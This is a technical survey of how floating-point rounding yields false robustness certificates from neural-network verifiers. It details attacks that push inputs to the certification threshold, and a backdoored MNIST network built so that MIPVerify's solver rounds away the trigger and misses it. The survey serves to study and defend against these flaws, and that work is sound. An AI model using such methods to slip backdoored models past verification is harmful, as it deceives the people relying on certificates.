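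Errors in the certifier may matter more than rounding in the network. Troxell and colleagues computed the exact robustness radius of some networks with a mixed-integer program, then tested verifiers at 0.999 times that radius. Several wrongly reported that the network was not robust. Troxell and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to numerical tolerances. The errors are safe because the verifier only fails to certify a network that is robust. But if a verifier overstated the radius by 0.1%, the shift for the CIFAR-10 network would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. About five images in 10,000 would lie within that shift, compared with 0.08 in 10,000 for float32 rounding.

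These figures all concern likely errors, but for Murray's CIFAR-10 network, the guaranteed bounds on the errors are on average slightly larger than the threshold L·ε.

### When the room disappears by construction

The count above assumes that ε was chosen without regard to the individual input. If the certifier instead reports the largest radius it can certify for each input, every certificate has almost no slack. With a loose Lipschitz constant, the conservatism remains, so most of these radii are still safe. With a complete verifier, c is zero as well, and an adversarial example lies just beyond the reported radius. In practice, programs usually find this radius by trying a series of values, which can leave some room, though smaller steps leave less. If the steps are 0.001 apart and the program reports the last value that passed, the true limit is typically a few ten-thousandths further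 out.

Linear classifiers have no room even without a search, because their radius is the exact distance to the decision boundary, which makes s and c both zero at the nearest boundary point. Jin and colleagues searched for adversarial examples within the computed radii of random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs. In the larger dimensions, they found one for about half of the classifiers when ordinary software computed the norm of the change, and for about 5% when they used a guaranteed upper bound on the norm. These rates are weak evidence about a neural network certified at a fixed radius.

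Jin and colleagues left neural network certificates no room by setting the radius to the distance of an adversarial example they had already found. They moved an image in steps of 10⁻⁵ until its predicted class changed, then asked the verifier to certify exactly the distance it had moved. The verifier should refuse, but the moved image is only just across the decision boundary, so a tiny numerical error can lead the verifier to certify the radius anyway.

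One can also keep the radius fixed and move the input. Jia and Rinard prove that if a network is continuous, is robust at some input and doesn't give every input the same class, then some inputs have arbitrarily little room. Robust training can move these inputs but can't eliminate them, because the smallest margin in the ball around an input changes continuously as the input moves. This margin is positive at the robust input and negative at an input of another class, so it takes every small positive value somewhere in between.

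Jia and Rinard looked for images that the verifier would barely certify. They darkened an image until the verifier certified it at one brightness but not at a slightly lower one. The two levels differed by less than 10⁻⁷, where the original image has brightness 1. A complete verifier is not conservative, and it accepts the brighter of the two images with almost no slack. CROWN's bounds need a larger margin, and it certified none of the MNIST images found this way.

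## Do wrong certificates appear in ordinary use?

In ordinary use, a team trains a network normally, fixes one radius in advance and certifies unaltered test inputs. For float32, certification rates suggest that rounding errors could affect only about 0.1 certificates among the 30,000 test images of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. This estimate relies on average slopes, so it needs checking against cases where people searched for false certificates or found wrong verdicts by accident. All of these cases come from research, and Jin and colleagues knew of no certified classifier in deployment when they published their attacks.

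### A search from unaltered test images

Murray tested directly whether wrong certificates appear in ordinary use, using three float32 networks with 8 to 12 hidden layers that Tobler and colleagues had trained. He kept their ℓ2 radii (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10) and their exact-arithmetic certifier, so a false certificate could come only from rounding in the network itself. For each of the roughly 22,500 certified images, he searched within the radius for another image that the float32 network classifies differently.

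Both images had to be 8-bit, so their pixel values move in steps, or levels, of 1/255. At these radii, pixels can change by only a few levels on average. In an MNIST image, a change of size 0.3 spread evenly over all 784 pixels moves each one by fewer than three levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a radius of 0.141 allows at most 1,292 of them to move by one level.

Murray's search found no counterexample to any certificate. It used projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly moves the image a short way in a direction that lowers the margin and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball. Murray took 200 steps of size ε/10 with five restarts, which gives about 1,000 candidates per certificate and over 20 million in total. He ran the attack on a float64 version of the network and rounded each candidate to an 8-bit image. If the rounding pushed a candidate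 out of the ball, he moved the most-changed pixels back one level at a time until it was inside again. The float32 network then classified the result.

An incomplete search like this one cannot prove that no counterexample exists. The ball around a single MNIST image contains far more 8-bit images than anyone could try, and there are many more float32 inputs between them. Still, the same method found false certificates at the same radii in networks whose weights Murray had altered to amplify rounding, so it can find them when rounding errors are large.

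For CIFAR-10, there is also some evidence beyond 8-bit images, because the attacks Murray used to measure how loose the certifier is were not restricted to them. If the certifier had certified any image for which these attacks found an adversarial example, that would have been a false certificate at the standard radius. But Murray reports false certificates for the unaltered networks only at radii "of no practical interest".

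The null result is consistent with the estimate that only 0.1 certificates are at risk, but it can't confirm a rate that low, because even a perfect search would probably find nothing. If the test images are treated as a random sample, finding no wrong certificates among about 22,500 gives 95% confidence that this search could refute fewer than about 1 in 7,500. The result also covers only one certifier, which is protected by a loose bound and by having no rounding of its own, while complete verifiers that compute in floating point have neither protection.

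### Attacks that succeed on unaltered images

Jin and colleagues also used unmodified test images and trained weights, yet they report success rates of up to 23% for linear classifiers on MNIST and about 16% for a normally trained MNIST network. These rates depend on how they defined success and chose the radius.

The certifier computes a radius R̃. In the weak threat model, an attack succeeds if the changed input gets a different class and ordinary software computes its distance from the original as at most R̃. Software can round that distance down, so the true distance may exceed R̃ and the certificate may still be correct. The strong threat model uses a guaranteed upper bound on the distance instead, so a successful attack always reveals a false certificate.

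For linear classifiers, Jin and colleagues used a method they call rounding search:

1. Find the shortest direction to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, the weight vector gives this direction.
2. Move the input by R̃ in that direction, which puts it almost exactly on the boundary.
3. Vary the change slightly. For each coordinate, pick at random the current value or one of the two nearest floating-point numbers on either side. Repeat this thousands of times, and keep any version that flips the class without exceeding R̃.

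An ordinary gradient attack would probably not find these points, because float64 has about 131,000 numbers between 10 and 10 + 2⁻³² and rounding doesn't follow the gradient.

Jin and colleagues trained 45 linear classifiers (support vector machines), one for each pair of MNIST digits. They attacked about 2,000 test images per classifier and tried 5,000 variations for each image. In the weak model, they succeeded at least once against 44 of the 45 classifiers. The highest success rate was 23.24%, for the digits 1 and 5, but the median was 2.2%. In the strong model, they succeeded against 11 classifiers, and the highest rate was 0.16%, or three images. Across all 45 classifiers, about 15 of some 90,000 strong-model attacks succeeded.

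The average success rate is about 200 times lower in the strong model. Most of the weak-model successes may therefore come more from rounding in the measured distance than from false certificates. However, the strong model could miss some false certificates, because its upper bound on the distance can exceed the true distance.

There is good evidence that rounding causes these failures. About half of the weak-model attacks on random linear classifiers succeeded, and the computed radius was too large in about half of the cases, as one would expect if rounding goes up as often as down. When Jin and colleagues replaced the computed radius with a guaranteed lower bound, no attack on these classifiers succeeded in either threat model.

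For neural networks, Jin and colleagues moved in steps of 10⁻⁵ until they reached an adversarial example, then asked a verifier to certify that example's distance. A ReLU network is a linear function near any given image, and they used that function, found by dropping the ReLUs that are switched off, to choose the direction of each step. They ran these attacks only in the weak model and tested two verifiers: β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to CROWN, and a mixed-integer program solved with Gurobi.

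| Classifier | Certifier | Radius | Successful attacks | Threat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 linear classifiers, pairs of digits | Exact formula | Computed distance to the boundary | Up to 23.24% | Weak |
| 45 linear classifiers, pairs of digits | Exact formula | Computed distance to the boundary | Up to 0.16% | Strong |
| Network with 1 hidden neuron, positive weights | β-CROWN | Distance of a known adversarial example | 53 of 2,078 (2.6%) | Weak |
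| Network with 100 hidden neurons, positive weights | Mixed-integer program | Distance of a known adversarial example | 5,108 of 8,406 (60.8%) | Weak |
| Network with 100 hidden neurons, normal training | Mixed-integer program | Distance of a known adversarial example | 1,531 of 9,671 (15.8%) | Weak |

Only the last network comes close to ordinary use. For the other two, Jin and colleagues forced the hidden layers' weights and biases to be positive during training, so that the ReLUs stay on and the direction to the boundary is easy to compute. This also removes conservatism, because bound propagation loses no precision on a ReLU that stays on throughout the ball. The network with 100 hidden neurons and positive weights was only 84.1% accurate, compared with 96.7% for the normally trained one.

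### Would the attacks work at a fixed radius?

None of the radii in the table meets the condition that the team fixes the radius in advance. Each is at least as large as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which leaves no margin for rounding error. If this choice of radius explains the high rates, those rates should fall sharply when the radius is fixed in advance.

Jin and colleagues give an example of a linear classifier with pixel values from 0 to 255, where the computed radius is 333.6087764918925 and the adversarial image lies at a computed distance of 333.6087764918924. The difference is about 10⁻¹³, one or two times the gap between neighbouring float64 numbers. At a fixed ε, an error in the radius changes whether an image is certified only if ε falls between the exact radius and the computed one. If the images' radii are spread over 100 units or more, an error of 10⁻¹³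 would affect no more than about one image in 10¹⁵.

The network results are harder to assess. The final image is at most one step past the boundary, so an error equivalent to 10⁻⁵ in the radius can be enough for a false certificate. If a verifier overstated every radius by 10⁻⁵ and the true radii were spread evenly over one unit, a fixed ε would produce 0.1 false certificates per 10,000 images. But the verifier's real errors could be larger, because the attack doesn't necessarily find the nearest adversarial example. If a much closer one exists, the verifier has overstated the radius by much more than 10⁻⁵. One could measure this by running the verifier at slightly larger radii, such as the known distance plus 10⁻⁴, and seeing when it stops certifying them.

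It is also unclear how many of the network failures come from rounding. Optimisation solvers stop when a solution is correct to within a tolerance, typically around 10⁻⁶, and Jin and colleagues don't separate the effect of these tolerances from that of rounding. The 15.8% is therefore a failure rate for the whole verifier at the limit of what it can certify.

Murray's experiments support the view that the choice of input and radius matters most. On the same three networks, he easily found false certificates when he could choose both, but he found none when he started from test images at the standard radii.

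### Wrong verdicts found by accident

Jia and Rinard cite two early reports of verifier errors that came to light without an attack, but neither error is a false certificate. In 2018, Wang and colleagues reported that Reluplex, one of the first complete verifiers, occasionally produced false adversarial examples because of floating-point error. A false adversarial example makes a verifier reject an input that may be robust. In 2020, Guidotti and colleagues reported that MIPVerify sometimes returned "not a number", which certifies nothing, on networks from which they had removed some of the weights.

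A larger collection comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which verifiers work on the same set of problems. Each problem has a network, a property to prove and a time limit, and many of the properties are robustness at a fixed radius. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When verifiers disagree, one that claims a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. If the counterexample does violate the property, they count every claimed proof of that property as incorrect. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one.

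*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another because of rounding. The organisers had not noticed this problem in earlier years. They therefore scored the competition twice, first requiring a counterexample to violate the property exactly and then allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The table gives the main-track results, where "proofs" are properties that a verifier claimed to have proven and that the organisers accepted.

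| Verifier | Proofs, no tolerance | Incorrect, no tolerance | Proofs, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Incorrect, tolerance 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 0 | 1,493 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 5 | 1,370 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 0 | 1,072 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 2 | 908 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 0 | 810 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 0 | 728 | 19 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 55 | 740 | 437 |

SobolBox samples inputs and optimises over them, and can report a property as proven when it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound, so SobolBox's errors are not evidence about rounding.

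The other verifiers had 7 incorrect results without the tolerance. Some of these may not be false proofs, because the count also includes claimed violations without a valid counterexample. With the tolerance, each verifier's count of incorrect results rose by exactly as much as its count of accepted proofs fell. Excluding SobolBox, the tolerance turned 51 accepted proofs into errors, or 0.8% of the total.

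These 51 proofs may well be correct. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that a tolerance changes the problem, so one verifier can correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a counterexample to the relaxed version. PyRAT, for example, has two proofs counted as errors, but its developers describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic. If it is, both proofs are correct and look wrong only because of the tolerance.

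The 0.8% rate is far higher than one would expect for ordinary test images because the competition deliberately uses hard problems. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from ordinary test sets, and about 5% of them timed out. He then picked 60 problems for the competition, 18 of which (30%) had timed out. Other benchmarks have no margin for rounding error. In one that encodes logic puzzles as networks, a counterexample must make one output exactly 0, because that output is positive for any input that isn't a valid assignment of true and false.

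However, the competition can miss false certificates, because it detects one only if some verifier finds a counterexample. To make detection more likely, one benchmark includes problems with planted counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find.

For 2026, the organisers changed the rules so that a counterexample counts against a claimed proof only if it lies within the allowed inputs and violates the property when the network runs in a fixed reference environment, with no tolerance on either condition. If the output only comes within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, the verifier that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise verifiers that claimed a proof.

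Even so, Ladner and colleagues list 1,135 incorrect results in the main track, again without separating false proofs from missing counterexamples. Agate, a new verifier, had 955 of them, and its developer says a last-minute bug made it output invalid counterexamples. SobolBox had 2. The organisers give no causes for the other 178, which came from NeuralSAT (94), nnenum (58), SuperSimple (14), ACT (10), CORA (1) and α,β-CROWN (1).

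Some of the 178 errors could be due to rounding, but their uneven distribution points to faults in particular programs. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN ran on the same type of GPU machine, and the organisers accepted 2,637 answers from NeuralSAT and 3,164 from α,β-CROWN. If rounding near the decision boundary were the main cause, their error counts would probably be closer than 94 and 1. In both years, the organisers blame rounding for disagreements over whether a counterexample is valid, but they don't attribute any specific false certificate to it.

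## What if someone chooses the input?

Ordinary test images are rarely close enough to a certifier's threshold for float32 rounding to matter, but an attacker who can query the certifier can adjust an image until it is. Jia and Rinard did this with a complete verifier, and Murray did something similar with a Lipschitz certifier.

### Why such inputs always exist

Suppose a toy classifier has a single input x and its margin is x, and we certify it at radius 0.1. The smallest margin in the ball around x is x − 0.1. At x = 0.5 this is 0.4, which leaves plenty of room for rounding error. At x = 0.1000001 it is only 10⁻⁷. The classifier is still robust in exact arithmetic, so a complete verifier has to issue the certificate, but a rounding error of 2 × 10⁻⁷ is enough to make the certificate false.

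Jia and Rinard's existence proof covers any continuous network that is robust at one input and assigns a different class to another. As the input moves from the first to the second, the smallest margin in the ball around it goes from positive to negative. This margin changes continuously, because a small step moves every point of the ball by the same small distance and so barely changes the scores. It must therefore pass through every small positive value, including 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹².

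The same reasoning shows how fine a search has to be. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, then moving the input a distance d changes the smallest margin in the ball around it by at most L·d. So if an exact verifier certifies one input and rejects another at distance d, the certified input's smallest margin is at most L·d. With L = 5 and d = 10⁻⁷, that is 5 × 10⁻⁷, and float32 rounding errors can be that large.

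### The attack on MIPVerify

Jia and Rinard trained one small network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, each with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. They trained on adversarial examples and added a penalty that discourages ReLUs from switching on or off within the ball, which makes verification faster. MIPVerify certified 94.63% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. From each test set, the researchers drew 32 certified images at random and attacked them in three steps:

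1. Dim the image. Multiply every pixel by a brightness α, and look for a value that MIPVerify certifies just above one that it rejects. Halving the gap repeatedly brings it below 10⁻⁷ after about 24 rounds. Near the threshold the solver often became extremely slow. When it ran over its time limit of six minutes, they tried a grid of 16 values instead.
2. Find the least safe point in the ball. Ask MIPVerify whether every point in the ball has a margin above some value τ, and adjust τ until a "yes" and a "no" are less than 10⁻⁷ apart. The "no" comes with a point x₁ whose margin is about as small as any in the ball. The solver could in principle minimise the margin directly, but its own numerical errors made repeated yes-or-no questions more reliable.
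3. Look for a rounding fluctuation. Add random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to a small tile of pixels in x₁, run the network, and keep the change if the margin falls. Do this for all the tiles, up to 1,000 times over. The tiles are small because rounding errors tend to cancel when many pixels change at once.

The attack succeeds if the final image is within ε of the dimmed one but the network classifies it differently. Measuring an ℓ∞ distance takes only subtractions and a maximum, so errors don't accumulate. Jia and Rinard also required the distance to be within ε in both float32 and float64. Their successes therefore don't depend on software rounding the distance down, as those of the weak-model attacks of Jin and colleagues do.

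They ran the last step separately against five float32 implementations of the network, for a total of 320 cases. It succeeded in 82, about a quarter.

| Implementation | MNIST, of 32 images | CIFAR-10, of 32 images |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default convolution | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, default-style convolution (implicit matrix multiplication) | 3 | 6 |
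| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |
| All five | 16 of 160 | 66 of 160 |

Winograd's method, which has the largest rounding errors of the five, accounts for 32 of the 82 successes. But every implementation failed at least once on each dataset, including the plain matrix multiplication on a CPU.

### Why the other cases failed

Many of the failures occurred because the solver was too slow. In a technical report with the same success counts, Jia and Rinard say they obtained a usable x₁ within the time limit for only 18 of the MNIST images and 26 of the CIFAR-10 images. The last step never ran on the other 20 images, which account for 100 of the 238 failures.

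In the remaining cases, the outcome depended largely on the margin that the implementation computed at x₁ before any random changes. The attack always succeeded when this margin was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, which happened in 35 cases. In 18 of these, the margin was negative, so x₁ was already an adversarial example. The largest starting margin that the attack overcame was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. One case started from 3.7, far more than float32 rounding could overcome in such a network. A margin that large means that the search for α stopped early, while the dimmed image was still far from being misclassified.

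The successes that started from larger margins are weaker evidence about rounding. Over 1,000 rounds, the random changes can add up to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per pixel, so part of the fall in the margin may be real rather than a rounding error if x₁ was not quite the least safe point. The certificate is false either way, but the error may come partly from the solver.

In the technical report, Jia and Rinard also tested how much the leftover room mattered. For each image, they lowered the predicted class's score by a constant equal to the remaining room, which leaves the certificate valid in exact arithmetic. Successful attacks rose from 82 to 115. With Winograd's method, the attack worked on 43 of the 44 images that had a usable x₁, up from 32. With the other four implementations, it still failed in 104 of 176 cases, so leftover room was not the only obstacle there. An attacker who controls only the input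 can't change the scores this way, but could get some of the same benefit from a faster verifier or more time.

### Does conservatism protect the other certifiers?

Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN on the MNIST images. It certified 29 of the 32 originals and none of the dimmed versions, while MIPVerify certified every image in both sets. CROWN's looser bounds were tight enough for most of the originals, but the dimmed images had too little margin for CROWN to certify them.

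This comparison shows only that images aimed at MIPVerify don't fool CROWN. An attacker could aim at CROWN instead by dimming an image until CROWN's own bound is barely positive. The slack would then be close to zero, but rounding would still have to overcome any remaining conservatism to change the class. How much remains depends on the network and the radius. If every ReLU stays on or stays off throughout the ball, the network is linear there and CROWN's bound is exact, so there is no conservatism. Jia and Rinard used this to build a network that fools CROWN. In an ordinary network, the ReLUs also stay fixed around almost any input if the radius is small enough.

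Murray asked the same question about Lipschitz certification and let the search choose both the input and the radius. He used the same three networks and exact-arithmetic certifier as in his search from unaltered test images. The new search first uses DeepFool, a standard attack, to find a point near a test image that the network assigns to another class. It then repeatedly halves the line between the two until it has a pair of points on opposite sides of the decision boundary, with one certified at a radius that reaches the other. Finally, it moves the certified point outwards as far as the certificate allows, to maximize the radius.

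The search found false certificates for all three networks in all three number formats, and Murray stopped at 30 for each combination. He rechecked all 270 in exact rational arithmetic, confirming the distance, the certificate and the two different classes. The radii are tiny:

| Format | Smallest radius | Largest radius | Largest radius, in 8-bit pixel levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 10⁻¹² |
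| float32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0005 |
| float16 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 |

A short calculation explains why they are so small. Let K be the average rate at which the exact margin really falls between the certified point x and its neighbour x′, and let Δe be the amount by which rounding favours x over x′. At distance ε, the computed margin at x is at most K·ε + Δe, because the computed margin at x′ is zero or less. The certifier demands more than L·ε. Both can hold only if

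ε < Δe / (L − K)

With L = 5, K = 1 and Δe = 4 × 10⁻⁶, a false certificate is possible only at a radius below 10⁻⁶. At ε = 0.3, the rounding errors would have to differ by 1.2. A complete verifier has no such limit, because it doesn't overestimate how far the margin falls. That is why the attack on MIPVerify works at the full radius of 0.1, while Murray's counterexamples exist only at tiny radii.

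Conservatism thus doesn't make a Lipschitz certifier sound for the deployed network, but in float32 it limits false certificates to distances too small for anyone to want a certificate. It protects less in float16. A radius of 9 × 10⁻³ is small, but it lets five pixels of an 8-bit image change by one level each.

Two different 8-bit images are at least 0.0039 apart, so none of Murray's float32 pairs could consist of two ordinary image files. The dimmed images of Jia and Rinard also have pixel values that an 8-bit file can't store. If a system accepts only 8-bit images, the input can't vary continuously, so the proof that some inputs have arbitrarily little room doesn't apply. But there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible 8-bit images of MNIST's size, so some of them probably come extremely close to the threshold. Finding them would be harder, and neither Murray nor Jia and Rinard tried to.

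### What would an attacker gain?

A successful attack produces a certified image and a neighbour that the network classifies differently. Whether this harms anyone depends on what the certificate is for. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three uses of certification. It can be part of training, measure the share of a test set that is provably robust, or check every incoming input, with the model abstaining if the check fails.

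An attacker has the most opportunity at the check on incoming inputs, since they decide what to submit. But the neighbour also has to pass that check. In the pairs that fooled MIPVerify, the neighbour would almost certainly fail, because the dimmed image lies within ε of it and belongs to another class. The system would accept the dimmed image with its original class and abstain on the neighbour.

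A more useful attack would start from a genuine image that the attacker didn't choose, and alter it by at most ε so that the result gets a wrong class and a certificate of radius ε. If every point within r of the genuine image has the right class, the altered image is at most ε − r away from such a point, so its certificate overstates the true radius by at least r. If rounding shifts the margin by 10⁻⁶, and the margin changes by 1 per unit of distance, the verifier overstates the radius by 10⁻⁶. The attack could then work only on genuine images within about 10⁻⁶ of the decision boundary, and natural images are almost never that close.

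An attacker can also get a wrong answer certified more easily, by moving the genuine image far enough into the wrong class. This takes a change of at least r + ε (0.6 if both are 0.3). The certificate can then be true even though the class is wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has already tampered with the input. Mangal and colleagues note that real attackers don't have to respect the norm bound, and that the bound assumes complete control over the input. A rounding attack needs that control down to changes of 10⁻⁷ in a pixel, which wouldn't survive a camera or a scanner.

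False certificates would matter more if a system checked an input once and relied on the result for later copies. A hypothetical upload service might certify an image, and other programs might later run the same network on slightly altered copies without a new check, because the certificate is supposed to rule out a change of class. Someone who supplied both the image and an altered copy could get a different class for each. This attack works at a useful radius against a complete verifier, but not against a Lipschitz certifier with ordinary float32 weights.

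An image constructed to receive a false certificate refutes a published claim that the verifier never issues one, but it doesn't change the certified accuracy on a standard test set that doesn't include it. VNN-COMP penalises incorrect proofs so heavily that a problem designed to sit on the threshold could change the ranking.

One good argument for taking the attacks seriously doesn't depend on any of these scenarios. Mangal and colleagues defend certification as a way out of the cycle in which new attacks defeat old defences and prompt new ones. If a certificate holds only for inputs that nobody has searched for, users are back in that cycle. Cullen and colleagues add that people who believe they have a guarantee may see no need for other security measures. They also recommend showing a model's certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This would hinder a search that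 depends on the verifier's answers, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who, as Jin and colleagues assume, has the weights and can run the verifier independently.

On the other side, Mangal and colleagues themselves wrote in 2023 that certified defences were "not widely adopted", so there was little for an attacker to target. The calculations above also support this view for ordinary float32 networks, because the attacker gains only about a millionth of a unit of distance and has easier options. But they assume that the rounding errors are small, and Murray points out that a certifier based on real arithmetic never checks that assumption.

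## What if someone supplies the network?

Someone who chooses a network's weights can make its rounding errors large, whereas attacks on an honestly trained float32 network have to work with tiny ones. This matters when someone accepts an outside network because a verifier passes it. The recipient might be a company that downloads a model with a published robustness score, the case Tobler and colleagues have in mind, or it might be a public authority. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, expect designated bodies to certify AI systems and think they may use verifiers to do it. In both cases the supplier picks the architecture and weights, while the recipient runs the verifier and measures accuracy on ordinary data.

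### A small signal next to a large number

Most of the constructed networks rely on the same arithmetic. Near 1,000,000, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart. If a program adds a signal of 0.3 to 1,000,000, the result rounds to 1,000,000.3125, and subtracting 1,000,000 again leaves 0.3125. The error is 0.0125, or about 4% of the signal. If the signal is 0.03, the sum rounds to exactly 1,000,000 and the signal is lost.

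In exact arithmetic, adding and subtracting the million has no effect. In float32, it makes the error about a million times larger than the error from storing 0.3 on its own, which is about 10⁻⁸. Each operation is as accurate as the format allows, but the subtraction removes the large number and leaves the error that it caused.

A certificate can go wrong because the verifier loses a signal that the network keeps, or because the network loses a signal that the verifier's calculation includes.

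### A complete verifier that loses the signal

Zombori and colleagues attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the verification question into a mixed-integer program. Their network centres on a neuron that computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is a weight larger than 2⁵³. In float64, adding the 1 last gives the correct answer, 1, but adding it to ω first rounds it away and gives 0.

The researchers assumed that the deployed network adds the bias (here, the 1) last, so the network runs correctly. The verifier passes the problem to a solver, which rearranges the sums by its own, often proprietary, rules. If the solver loses the 1 to rounding, it calculates that the neuron is always off, and the certificate is false even for the network in exact arithmetic.

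Their simplest network takes one number between 0 and 1 and assigns one class to the lower half of the range and another to the upper half. When the solver loses the 1, the lower class drops out of its calculation. Zombori and colleagues asked MIPVerify whether the input 0.75 has an adversarial example anywhere in the range. It does, but MIPVerify returned "no" for all 8,500 combinations of settings they tried with three solvers, two commercial and one open-source.

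A weight of 2⁵⁴ is easy to spot, so they also replaced it with smaller weights spread over 20 or 50 layers. These average about 6.5 or 2.1, respectively, and their product is still 2⁵⁴. At that product, MIPVerify was wrong about 92% to 99% of the networks with all three solvers, depending on the settings. At larger products, it was wrong about all of them.

They then used the neuron as a backdoor in a realistic classifier. They chose the MNIST network in which Tjeng and colleagues had found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. In the altered network, a top-left pixel brighter than 0.05 moves every prediction to the next digit. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so test accuracy stays at 98.11%. But every test image is now about 0.05 away from an image the network classifies differently, which is well inside the radius. The true adversarial error is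 therefore 100%, but MIPVerify still reported 4.38%.

Unlike this attack, the attacks on inputs push an image across a boundary that is already within about 10⁻⁶ of it. Here the exact margin inside the ball is clearly negative, but the verifier reports it as positive because rounding in its arithmetic removes the effect of part of the network.

Zombori and colleagues also ran four other verifiers, with little or no tuning, and describe the results as preliminary.

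| Verifier | Simple network | MNIST network with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | Found the adversarial example | Not tested |
| Neurify | Missed it at radii above about 0.85 | Called all 1,000 images safe |
| nnenum | Missed it after a small change to the network | Called 180 of 980 images safe, left 800 undecided |
| RefinePoly | Not tested | Called 33 of 980 images safe, left the rest undecided |

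None of the images is safe, so every "safe" in the last column is wrong. Neurify's failure may be a bug, since its bounds included infinities and "not a number" values. RefinePoly combines DeepPoly with a mixed-integer solver. Singh and colleagues present DeepPoly as sound for floating point, so RefinePoly's 33 errors could come from the solver. ReluVal did better because it encloses each value in an interval and rounds outwards. However, it rounds by a fixed constant, and Zombori and colleagues think someone could design a network to defeat that too.

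Ordinary attacks did find the backdoor. Projected gradient descent succeeded on more than 30% of the test images and a second standard attack on more than 90%, compared with less than 3% on the original network. A buyer who tested the network as well as verifying it would have noticed. But when the trigger depended on a pattern of several pixels, both success rates fell to the level of the original network.

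### The defence that Zombori and colleagues propose

Their defence is to change every weight at random by a tiny relative amount, such as one part in a billion, before verification. This barely changes the outputs of a network that wasn't built to fool the verifier. At this noise level the original MNIST network kept its accuracy, and MIPVerify gave the same verdict as before on every test image.

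In the altered network, the two copies of ω no longer cancel. With ω = 2⁵⁴, a change of one part in a billion leaves a remainder of up to tens of millions instead of 1. About half the time, the remainder is positive and the switch still works, but it no longer depends on a 1 that the solver can lose to rounding, so the solver's calculation includes the switch. Otherwise, the remainder is negative, which keeps the neuron off permanently and disables the backdoor.

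Zombori and colleagues added random noise to the backdoored MNIST network, choosing noise that left the switch working, and ran MIPVerify again. It now found an adversarial example for 98.3% of the test images with noise of one part in a billion, and for 75.85% with noise of one part in a thousand. Because a single draw of noise exposes the backdoor only about half the time, they suggest either repeating the verification with fresh noise or approving the altered copy instead of the original. Approving the copy is safe if the noise has disabled the backdoor. They claim only that this stops their own attack, and they expect other attacks to be possible.

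They also considered having the verifier compute with more digits than the network. This might stop the attack described here, but they point out that a supplier could then reverse the attack by making the network lose a signal that the verifier keeps.

### Layers that the verifier merges

Jia and Rinard built a network to mislead CROWN, which had certified none of the dimmed images that worked against MIPVerify. If a ReLU stays on throughout the ball, it has no effect there, so the layers before and after it are equivalent to a single linear layer. To save time, verifiers multiply the two weight matrices and use the product, but the deployed network still runs the layers one at a time.

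The two calculations agree in exact arithmetic but round at different points. Suppose a machine keeps only two digits, and an input of 1.7 passes through weights of 1.4 and then 1.6. Running the layers one at a time gives 1.4 × 1.7 = 2.38, which rounds to 2.4, and then 1.6 × 2.4 = 3.84, which rounds to 3.8. Merging the weights first gives 1.4 × 1.6 = 2.24, which rounds to 2.2, and then 2.2 × 1.7 = 3.74, which rounds to 3.7.

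In Jia and Rinard's network, which takes a 13 × 13 image, this difference decides the class. One score is a constant 10⁻⁷, and the other is the output of a neuron whose bias is just negative enough to keep it at 0 throughout the ball. In exact arithmetic the constant is always the larger score, and CROWN certifies the input. Every ReLU is either always on or always off in the ball, so CROWN's bounds are exact, and the slack and the conservatism together come to 10⁻⁷. Float32 numbers between 1 and 2 are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so if the neuron's sum is above 1 before the bias cancels it, one rounding step can exceed the margin. Jia and Rinard found adversarial examples for all five PyTorch implementations they tested.

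This result is weaker than the backdoor because the network has random weights and does nothing useful, and its designers fitted it to a single input. Still, it shows that the looseness of an incomplete verifier depends on the network as well as the method, so a supplier can remove it. A score of 10⁻⁷ would look odd, but Jia and Rinard note that multiplying the outputs by 10⁷ brings the scores into a normal range and enlarges the rounding errors by the same factor.

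### Large biases that cancel

Murray carried out the reverse attack, in which the network loses the signal to rounding and the certifier makes no rounding errors. He used the exact-arithmetic certifier of Tobler and colleagues. His search from test images had refuted none of its certificates for the three naturally trained networks. He then altered these networks by adding a large bias to every neuron in the last hidden layer and a compensating bias to the output layer.

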